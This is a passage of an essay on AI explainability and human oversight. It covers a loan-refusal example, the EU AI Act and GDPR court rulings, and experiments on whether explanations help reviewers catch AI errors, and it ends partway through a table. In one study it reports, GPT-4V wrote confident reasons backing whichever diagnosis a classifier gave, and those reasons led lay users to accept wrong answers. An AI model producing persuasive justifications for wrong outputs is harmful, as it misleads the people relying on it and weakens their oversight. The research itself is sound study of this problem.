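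Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints 100 residents as litter constables, choosing them at random in secret and keeping no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter. The constable can't show that he has any authority over you, and Lazar thinks the town has therefore failed to give him any.

On this view, institutions owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, and only secondarily to the person affected. They don't have to explain every decision, as long as they could explain any of them, if asked, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow. Citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what data it uses and who authorised it, but not the technical details of the model.

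Lazar would not accept perfect oversight as a substitute, since he thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. But citizens would use these explanations to check on the powerful and, if necessary, replace them, which is a kind of oversight. His argument therefore separates explainability more clearly from the work of an assigned overseer than from oversight in a broad sense. Vaassen's example of the student separates the two more clearly, because she isn't checking on anyone.

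### A refused loan

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues instead that explanations should go to whoever uses the system, because their main ethical purpose is to let a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an output. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her debts are too high for her income, she may find this interesting, but she can't judge, as a loan officer can, whether they are high enough to justify the refusal. Robbins accepts, though, that applicants should sometimes get explanations for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake.

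Suppose Ana earns 2,500 a month, and the bank's records show that 1,000 of it, or 40%, goes on debt payments. The bank's opaque model turns her down. The bank's staff vary the inputs and find that the model would have approved her at 30%. But the records still include a car loan of 300 a month that Ana paid off in the spring, so she actually pays 700, or 28%.

| | Needs to know | Could then |
|---|---|---|
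| Ana | Which figures the bank used, and which changes within her reach would get her the loan | Correct the record, change her finances or try another bank |
| Loan officer | Whether the data and reasons behind this refusal are sound, and whether Ana is an exception | Confirm or override the refusal |
| Developer | Whether the fault lies in the data or the model, and how many other cases it affects | Repair the system |
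| Regulator | Whether the bank's criteria are lawful, and how refusals and errors fall on different groups | Order changes or penalise the bank |

Suppose the bank tells all four that debt payments of 1,000 were too high for an income of 2,500. Ana spots the mistake at once. The loan officer sees a sensible explanation and has no reason to doubt the figure. The developer learns about one refusal, but not that paid-off loans stay in the records for months. The regulator can't tell whether the bank turns down people from one district more often than people elsewhere with the same finances. If the bank gave them the model's internal numbers instead, the developer might make some progress, but Ana wouldn't understand them.

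Even an explanation written for Ana might not help her. If the bank only advised her to cut her debt payments by 250 a month, she might spend a year reducing them from 700 to 450, even though 700 was already low enough. If the record had been right, she could instead have qualified by earning about 833 more a month. Tools that look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision depend on an assumption about what counts as small. As Vaassen points out, one mortgage applicant may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another postcode, so people need several options to choose from.

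A simple published rule would come closer to serving all four. If the bank refused everyone above 30% and nobody else, Ana could plan ahead and the staff could check any refusal by hand, though the regulator would still want figures for different groups. Robbins thinks decisions needing an explanation should always work this way. He argues that a person can check a model's reasons only by knowing which considerations are acceptable, and anyone who knows that could write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

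This argument overlooks two possibilities. A bank may know that income and debt are acceptable considerations and skin colour is not, without knowing how much weight to give income and debt. It can learn the weights from repayment records. People can also recognise a bad reason that they would never have thought to list.

Robbins is more convincing when he argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on the system that makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she starts dancing. By the same reasoning, Ana's refusal calls for an explanation whether a person or a model made it. In his view, a system that detects signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls doesn't need to be explainable. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He thinks it can do no harm, because if it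 misses a case the operator is no worse off than without it. He does mention the worry that operators might stop listening for the signs themselves.

Robbins says that an explanation is needed when a decision could harm the people it affects. If so, it is odd to direct the explanation mainly to the system's user. Ana bears the consequences of the refusal, and in this case only she can see what is wrong with it.

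### Three replies

One reply, from London, is that we should not hold machines to a higher standard than people. A loan officer who says that Ana's debts worried him may be rationalising. Vaassen answers that the standard can be the same for both. A hiring committee might tell a rejected candidate that her references were unconvincing, and people need roughly that level of information from an AI system too. Lazar adds that institutions can say what procedure they followed, what evidence they used and who had the authority to decide, without examining anyone's private motives.

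In one respect, a model's decision is easier to examine than a person's. The bank can rerun Ana's application with one figure changed, but the officer can't forget her case and judge it afresh. The method has limits, as Lazar acknowledges in the case of race. Changing an applicant's recorded race may not change the output if the model can infer race from other data.

Another reply is that simpler disclosures would be enough. Buijsman describes proposals for organisations to publish a system's goals, what it optimises, its performance and biases, and how well human oversight and appeals work. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls opacity a defect of legitimacy but accepts "credible substitutes" for reasons, and does not require that anyone be able to dissect every output. Disclosures like these could meet much of Lazar's demand, and the throat patient would have learned from them what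 the system was maximising. But Ana would not learn from them that the bank has the wrong figure. Buijsman likewise concludes that such disclosures help people challenge a system as a whole but not individual decisions.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Ana's case partly supports this view, because she first needs to see her record, and the bank could show her that without explaining the model.

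The most troubling reply is that a plausible explanation can harm the person it is meant to help. Vredenburgh accepts that people who act on false explanations will change their behaviour without getting better results. She also considers the objection that a simplified account of a complex model may give people an illusion of understanding and so make it easier for an institution to treat them unfairly. If the bank gave Ana a false but reasonable-sounding reason, such as a short credit history, she would probably not appeal.

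Vredenburgh's response depends on the stakes. She would tolerate fairly abstract explanations from an institution that distributes important benefits, such as jobs. But when an institution imposes serious harms or decides on entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply. This standard is demanding because it could exclude the most accurate model available.

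### When nobody can act on the explanation

Vredenburgh writes that an explanation of why a welfare office denied someone benefits can't overturn the denial unless there is an appeals process, and that an appeals process has no effect if people don't know whether to appeal. Taken literally, this means that explanations and appeals are each worthless without the other.

People sometimes contest decisions that nobody has explained to them, but explanations allow more people to do so. Vredenburgh describes the case of Kyle Behm, whom several employers turned down for low-skill jobs after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father filed a discrimination complaint on that evidence alone. But his father was a retired lawyer, and most people in Kyle's position would not have known that they had grounds to complain.

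An institution could also have a human decide the case afresh for anyone who asks, as the government does in the GOV-1 example. The reviewer would not need to know why the system decided as it did. But a reviewer working from the bank's records would see the same 1,000 and probably refuse Ana again. She can prevent that only if she learns what figure the bank has.

How useful an explanation is in an appeal also depends on what the person hearing the appeal can change. To correct the car loan, Ana needs someone who can amend the record and reopen the case. If she argues that 40% is affordable for her because she pays no rent, she needs an officer who may make exceptions. If she thinks the bank shouldn't judge anyone by this ratio, the officer can't help her, and she has to reach whoever sets lending policy, or a regulator.

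The method itself was at fault in Australia's "Robodebt" scheme. The government's system looked for overpaid benefits by assuming that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned 2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned 1,000 a fortnight while claiming. Vredenburgh writes that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without knowing how the system had handled their own case. But each correction cancelled only one debt, and stopping the scheme from issuing more took someone with authority over it.

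People may also need help to use an explanation. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, claimants received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate". Before, they could have called a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. A state senator complained that they now had nobody to call. Vredenburgh argues that institutions should provide free experts who can explain a decision and help people challenge it.

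Some uses of an explanation don't require anyone at the institution to act. If the bank won't reconsider, Ana can still show another lender proof that she repaid the car loan, and the student can choose her courses once she knows what GOV-1 rewards. But these uses depend on the rules staying the same for long enough. If the bank retrains its model every three months, the advice it gives in March may no longer hold by June unless someone there has the authority to honour it.

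## Does the law tie explanation to oversight?

If the bank were in the European Union, Ana and the loan officer would both have some claim to information about the bank's model, but under different provisions and for different purposes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, sort job applications or form part of many medical devices. Some duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Ana's bank is the deployer, and also the provider if it built the model itself.

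### What overseers must be able to do

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also write instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Those measures include any technical aids for interpreting outputs, so the Act treats such aids as part of human oversight. Recital 72, part of the Act's introductory statement of reasons, presents transparency as a way to help deployers fulfil their obligations.

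Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
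- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

This list resembles Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. Understanding and interpretation are forms of epistemic access, while overriding and stopping the system require causal power.

But a person can interpret an output without being able to explain it. A radiologist who knows that a score of 0.8 means a bleed in 80% of such scans has interpreted the score correctly, even if she doesn't know why this scan received it. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account, and only those that are "available". Article 13 requires the instructions to cover a system's capacity to explain its outputs, but only "where applicable". The provider of an opaque model could therefore argue that error rates, confidence scores and a list of known weaknesses are enough to comply. A regulator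 could reply that for some uses they are not, and point to the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The text allows both readings. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification (2026) don't settle the matter, because they leave compliance with the requirements to later guidelines.

The Act's most specific oversight rule doesn't mention explanation. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. They can do this by comparing the images themselves, without knowing which features the system relied on. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate.

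Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This division of duties has a weakness, because a provider can supply an excellent explanation tool but has little control over a hospital that gives its radiologists ten seconds per scan.

### A separate right for the people affected

Article 86 appears in a different chapter, under the heading "Remedies". It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, except for critical infrastructure systems. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

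This explanation doesn't go to an overseer, and the right to it doesn't depend on whether anyone was overseeing the system. The right also applies when a human made the final decision based on the system's output. Austria's social affairs ministry says in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that the right is often a prerequisite for exercising other rights, such as claiming compensation or going to court.

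Article 86 would require the bank to tell Ana what part its model played in the refusal and that her debts were a main element of the decision. It is unclear from the wording whether the bank would also have to mention the figure of 1,000.

### When the duties apply

EU lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

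Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date of August 2026 did not change, so this right formally began well before the duty to build systems that people can oversee.

In practice, people may still be unable to use the right. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Act also does not cover high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates unless their design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. On a literal reading, a private bank that bought its credit model in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might not owe Ana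 an explanation under Article 86 even in 2029. She would do better to rely on data protection law.

### Two credit scores in court

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. Article 22 allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least in automated decisions of this kind. If a human really took part in the decision, the Article 22 rights therefore do not apply, and the right to information about the logic may not either.

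The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took up that question in December 2023, in its SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman whom the court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy when she asked which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

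According to the CJEU (2023), the German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know the logic. Bank staff could compare a score with other information they had about an applicant, but they could not check how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. A 2023 commentary in Verfassungsblog notes that this was the contested point, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit is a significant decision. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the deciding factor was that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, even if people at the bank were involved. The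 law firm Bristows adds, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know about it.

After SCHUFA, a company can't count on escaping Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each score. The court looked at what determined the outcome, which is a sensible test from the applicant's point of view but a poor test of whether an employee reviewed the case properly. In the invented example of 100 cases, the overseer with checkable explanations followed the system 93.2% of the time and caught half of the errors, while the overseer without explanations followed it 92.5% of the time and caught only three in ten. If a score is very accurate, even a perfect reviewer will follow it in almost all cases. To show that review is more than nominal, a bank would need evidence of what its reviewers examine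 and which errors they catch.

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it provided suggested that her credit was very good, which if anything made the refusal harder to understand.

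In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story that has nothing to do with how the company produced the score. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation isn't enough. The system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

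An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the explanation. The CJEU did not make these disclosures a general requirement. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An official may therefore check a formula that the applicant never sees. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake.

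The judgment ties explanation to oversight by the person affected, rather than by an assigned overseer. According to the CJEU, the main purpose of the right to an explanation of automated decisions is to let people express their views and contest the outcome. Those rights would not fully protect people who had to use them before they could understand the reasons. An employee whom the company asks to intervene would face the same difficulty. If she has only the score, she can listen to CK's objections but has little basis for deciding whether they answer the reasons for the refusal.

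The most useful part of the judgment for Ana may be the court's side remark that people can check whether their personal data are correct under the general right of access, which is separate from the right to an explanation of the logic. Ana could use the right of access to discover the outdated car loan.

### When adding a human reduces the duty to explain

The GDPR guarantees an explanation of the logic behind decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank that has an officer genuinely decide each case falls outside Article 22 and may owe the applicant less explanation of the model. To that extent, the law treats real human involvement as a substitute for explanation, which gives companies a reason to claim more human involvement than they have. The SCHUFA ruling makes those claims harder to defend, and Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of the remaining cases.

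| How the bank refuses Ana | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86, once it covers the system |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses her automatically | The logic actually applied to her data | Only what the GDPR does not already provide |
| An officer confirms almost every refusal the model suggests | Probably the same, following SCHUFA | Only what the GDPR does not already provide |
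| An officer weighs the model's output along with other evidence | No guaranteed explanation of the logic | The model's role and the main elements of the decision |

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the new right to have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. That is fair for fully automated decisions, but the new right matters more in the bottom row, where a human decides with AI assistance and the GDPR guarantees least. The balance could still shift, because a broader package that would amend the GDPR was awaiting final approval in July 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues.

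The AI Act, by contrast, doesn't let companies avoid its high-risk rules by adding a human. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, since it doesn't change the system's purpose or the area where it is used. The Act requires providers to build human oversight into high-risk systems, and they can't use that oversight to argue that a system isn't high-risk.

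### South Korea's parallel duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, while the EU's main high-risk duties are not yet in force. The Korean government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. The act regulates "high-impact" AI, a category that includes systems for hiring and loan screening.

Article 34 requires companies to plan how they will explain a high-impact system's final results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to train it, as far as technically feasible. It lists human management and supervision of the system as a separate requirement. The act also states, as a general principle, that people affected by AI should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation within technical and reasonable limits.

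Unlike the EU provisions on interpretation, the Korean list doesn't present explanation as a tool for the supervisor. A company could write explanations for loan applicants and have its supervisors work from error reports. Korea also requires explanation only where technically feasible, so the developer of an opaque model could argue that the model is too complex to explain. The CJEU has rejected that argument in the EU, where complexity doesn't remove the duty to explain an automated decision. Still, a Korean company has to provide for both explanation and supervision, so it can't use the presence of a supervisor as a reason not to plan for explanations.

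### From separate principles to a shared toolkit

Official guidance in Europe also kept explainability and oversight separate at first. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which sets out seven requirements, including human agency and oversight, and transparency, which covers explainability. The group considered all seven equally important and expected them to support each other, but it did not make either of these two a condition for the other. It did advise developers to test a system more extensively the less oversight people can exercise over it.

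The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight ties explanation more closely to oversight. It lists explainable decisions among the measures that make oversight effective, though it also warns about false confidence. Guidance like this doesn't have the force of the AI Act, but regulators and companies will probably turn to it when they have to decide what words like "interpret" and "effectively" require.

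### Should the law demand proof that oversight works?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The requirement therefore gives governments a false sense of security about flawed systems and lets institutions shift blame to the human overseers. Green proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that their planned oversight works. The public could review both before the agency went ahead.

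Article 14 is open to part of this criticism. It requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, but someone can be aware of a bias and still have it. A provider might try to satisfy the provision with a warning in the manual. The bias also depends on workload, incentives and how managers react to overrides, most of which the deployer controls. However, Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could read that as requiring evidence, although the Act doesn't specify what evidence.

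*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares two ways of checking whether a company complies. An inspector can use a checklist to establish whether there is a stop button, whether overseers have been trained and whether the screen shows explanations. This is cheap, but a company can pass even if its overseers miss most errors. The alternative is to give overseers realistic cases, including some that the system got wrong, and measure how often they intervene when they should.

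Such tests take far more resources, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. A radiologist who catches most errors in a quiet room may catch fewer on a night shift. The company would have to decide when to repeat the test, since updating the model can change the kinds of errors it makes. There is also no agreed standard for how many errors an overseer must catch.

Measuring how often an overseer catches errors can also take a long time. To estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 96 errors if the true rate is around half. If the system is wrong once in a hundred cases, that means reviewing about 9,600 cases, or 96 working days at 100 cases a day. The tester could plant errors to save time, but seeing errors far more often than in their normal work may make overseers more alert.

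These are good reasons not to require a full trial for every high-risk system, but they don't justify relying on checklists alone. Regulators could reserve large tests for the most dangerous uses, let hospitals with the same tool and similar working conditions pool their results, and accept less precise figures elsewhere. Even a small test would reveal an overseer who misses nearly everything. If she corrects only one of 20 planted errors, she is very unlikely to be catching half of them in her normal work.

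A harder objection to a mandatory test of error detection is that human involvement has other purposes. Someone who contests an automated decision under Article 22 has a right to have a human hear her case, even if that human is no more accurate than the system. The test should therefore apply where a company cites human oversight as a safeguard against errors, but the right to human intervention should not depend on passing it.

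A test could also settle whether explanations help overseers catch errors, which Article 14 leaves open. Some overseers would review cases with interpretation tools, such as heat maps, and others would review the same cases without them. If the overseers with heat maps caught fewer errors, the provider should remove or redesign the heat maps, even though they would have counted in its favour on a checklist.

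## Do explanations help reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

Researchers have run small experiments in which they give people an AI system's advice, show some of them an explanation too, and compare their decisions. In the early experiments, which Schemmer and colleagues pooled in a 2022 meta-analysis, people who saw explanations often decided no better than people who saw only the predictions. Explanations did help in a few experiments, including one on mushroom picking at a public art festival.

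Most of those explanations were rules or scores for each input. A language model can write a paragraph instead. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which users found such paragraphs more convincing than raw SHAP scores 93% of the time. The users also understood the model better, but this didn't affect whether they agreed with it.

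Four recent experiments compare AI advice with and without explanations and report at least some results separately for cases where the advice was wrong. All four used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, which is much older and weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### When people can't judge the reasons

In the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without advice from an AI, which was right about ten and wrong about two. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and a report on that version, Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), gives the same main figures as the preprint.

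Everyone saw the system's prediction and how confident it was. One group saw nothing else. The others also saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. A separate image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V wrote reasons to support whatever the classifier predicted.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with judging alone.

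| What people saw | System right | System wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With text from GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped people most when the system was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if the explanations made people follow the system more without helping them judge whether it was right.

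Text explanations still led to the highest overall accuracy, because the system was usually right. Over 1,000 such photographs, compared with people shown only the prediction, people shown text would give about 40 more right answers where the system was right and about 11 fewer where it was wrong. Anyone who looked only at the net gain of 29 right answers would recommend the text, much as final accuracy favoured persuasive explanations in the invented example of 100 cases.

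Overall, the kinds of explanation did not differ to a statistically significant degree. The extra damage from text when the system was wrong was significant (P = 0.035), but each person saw only two wrong predictions. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound especially confident.

In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a real warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues write that GPT-4V rarely described features that were absent, and more often applied a medical criterion to something faint or only partly present. A lay reader could see in the photograph that the mole was lopsided and feel that she had checked the explanation, without being able to check how often harmless moles are lopsided too.

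Lay people also could not tell good text explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and when the system was right, text's advantage over heat maps and similar photographs was clearest among the explanations they rated as poor. In an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that lay participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and that text made them more confident in their wrong answers.

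Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that needs no medical knowledge. They recruited 320 people online to predict, from a table of facts, whether a student had passed a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

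The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the system more often with a neutral explanation than with none. In the groups with explanations, reliance rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, although this comparison was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence. Reliance can rise like this without changing accuracy. If a system is right 70% of the time, following its right predictions 3 points more often adds 2.1 points to accuracy, and following its wrong ones 7 points more often subtracts the same amount.

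Accuracy did not fall as the text became more persuasive, contrary to what Marusich and colleagues had expected. The extremely persuasive text, which was full of exaggeration, raised reliance less than the neutral text did. It also slowed people down, perhaps because it made them wary.

This experiment and the lay half of the skin study conflict less than they seem to. If the changes Xu and colleagues measured also held for a system that was right 70% of the time, text would beat the prediction alone by only 1.4 points, which is probably too small a difference to detect with 80 people in each condition.

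The explanations in the second experiment also gave people little new information. Someone judging a 17-year-old who studies five to ten hours a week and has never failed a class could already see those facts in the table. An estimate of the prediction's uncertainty would have been new. In a 2024 experiment, some of the same researchers found that such estimates improved people's decisions compared with predictions alone.

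### Reasons to say no

Organisations also use AI for judgements that have no confirmed right answer, such as which ideas deserve support. MIT Solve, a platform at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for projects that address social problems. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 228 people screened 48 real submissions to MIT Solve's health equity challenge. The researchers counted 72 of these people as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 were community screeners.

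GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission. Some screeners worked without it, some saw only the recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when they saw reasons. On factual criteria, the reasons made no significant difference. These results leave the question in the paper's title open, because following a recommendation more often helps only if the recommendation is good.

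A year later, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) retitled the work *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. It covers 3,002 decisions. Written reasons again made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations, but their decisions were no better than with recommendations alone. The reasons also seemed to lead people to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

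The latest version is even more negative, judging by the passages quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026). In that version, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. People who saw reasons were particularly likely to accept advice to reject a submission, and they turned down more ideas that an expert panel wanted to advance. The researchers think people relied on the explanations instead of checking for themselves.

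The 2025 version had found that people did better with either kind of advice than alone. Both versions appear to describe the same experiment, so the result presumably changed because the analysis did. So it is safer to conclude that written reasons added nothing to the advice than that they cancelled its benefit.

A manager who tracked only how often staff agreed with the system would not notice this. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the latest version, reports that people agreed with the system roughly 75% of the time whether or not it gave reasons, compared with 54% among people who never saw its advice. If those figures are right, the reasons mainly changed which recommendations people followed.

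"Wrong" also has a weaker meaning here than in the skin study. The standard was the expert panel's judgement, and nobody knows which rejected projects would have succeeded. If the panel liked unusual ideas more than GPT-4 did, some of the apparent errors were differences of opinion. The finding still matters, because an organisation that employs people to apply its own standards doesn't want them to follow a fluent explanation instead.

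### Do experts resist wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, which was to name the condition in each photograph instead of choosing between two options. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training when the system was wrong.

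The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, because the physicians' accuracy was already too low to fall much. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. If they would have diagnosed 11.5% of those cases correctly on their own, bad advice could have changed only about 44 right answers to wrong ones across all 153 physicians, or about 11 for each kind of explanation. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the system's would also have been misled, but her score would not have changed.

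A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more convincing. Xu and colleagues found that the share of participants who were right only when the system was right was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people can treat it as part of the evidence.

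The physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the system's prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the prediction and a text explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, as Digital Health Insights points out, although Zewe writes that clinicians performed best without explanations.

Text did help the physicians know when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without AI, and text helped even when the system was wrong. That could matter a good deal in practice, since a doctor who knows she is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague. For the lay participants, text made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the system was wrong.

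Wrong advice can mislead specialists as well. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 written questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from a system built on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported the system's answer and could then change their own.

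The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician had been right and the system was wrong, physicians who thought none of the cited sources supported the system's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

Chanda and colleagues did not test whether citations cause this, because every physician saw them. Doctors who already doubt an answer may also read its sources more critically. Relying on the citations was generally sensible, since the system was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found support for its answer, compared with 66% otherwise. But even a generally reliable guide can lead people to accept errors that look well supported.

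The same data show that reviewers could become more accurate while catching fewer of the system's errors. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or the system's answer was right, but not both. The physicians ended up right in 141 of these. If they had always followed the system, they would have been right in 171, but they would have caught none of its 48 errors in this group. They actually caught 31.

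Explanations in specialists' own terms have modestly improved diagnostic accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with added explanations modelled on how dermatologists describe a lesion. Balanced accuracy averages the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that a person identifies correctly. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier paper, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. Neither result shows whether the dermatologists caught more of the system's errors.

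At MIT Solve, by contrast, expertise made no difference in the 2024 analysis. The experts knew the organisation and its competitions but couldn't use that knowledge to check whether a new idea would work, whereas the physicians could compare an explanation with what they knew about skin disease. Expertise seems to protect reviewers when it lets them test the reasons they read, and a job title or long service may not give them that ability.

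### Why did radiologists do better with step-by-step reasoning?

One experiment seems to strongly support giving reviewers explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Each case came from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and included a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis as a short answer, as a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or with step-by-step reasoning.

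Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (P = 0.040). The list of five did not significantly improve accuracy over working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The figures on how often radiologists followed the advice don't support that conclusion for the comparison with the short answer. Each range in the table covers cases with both correct and incorrect explanations from GPT-4.

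| Format | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
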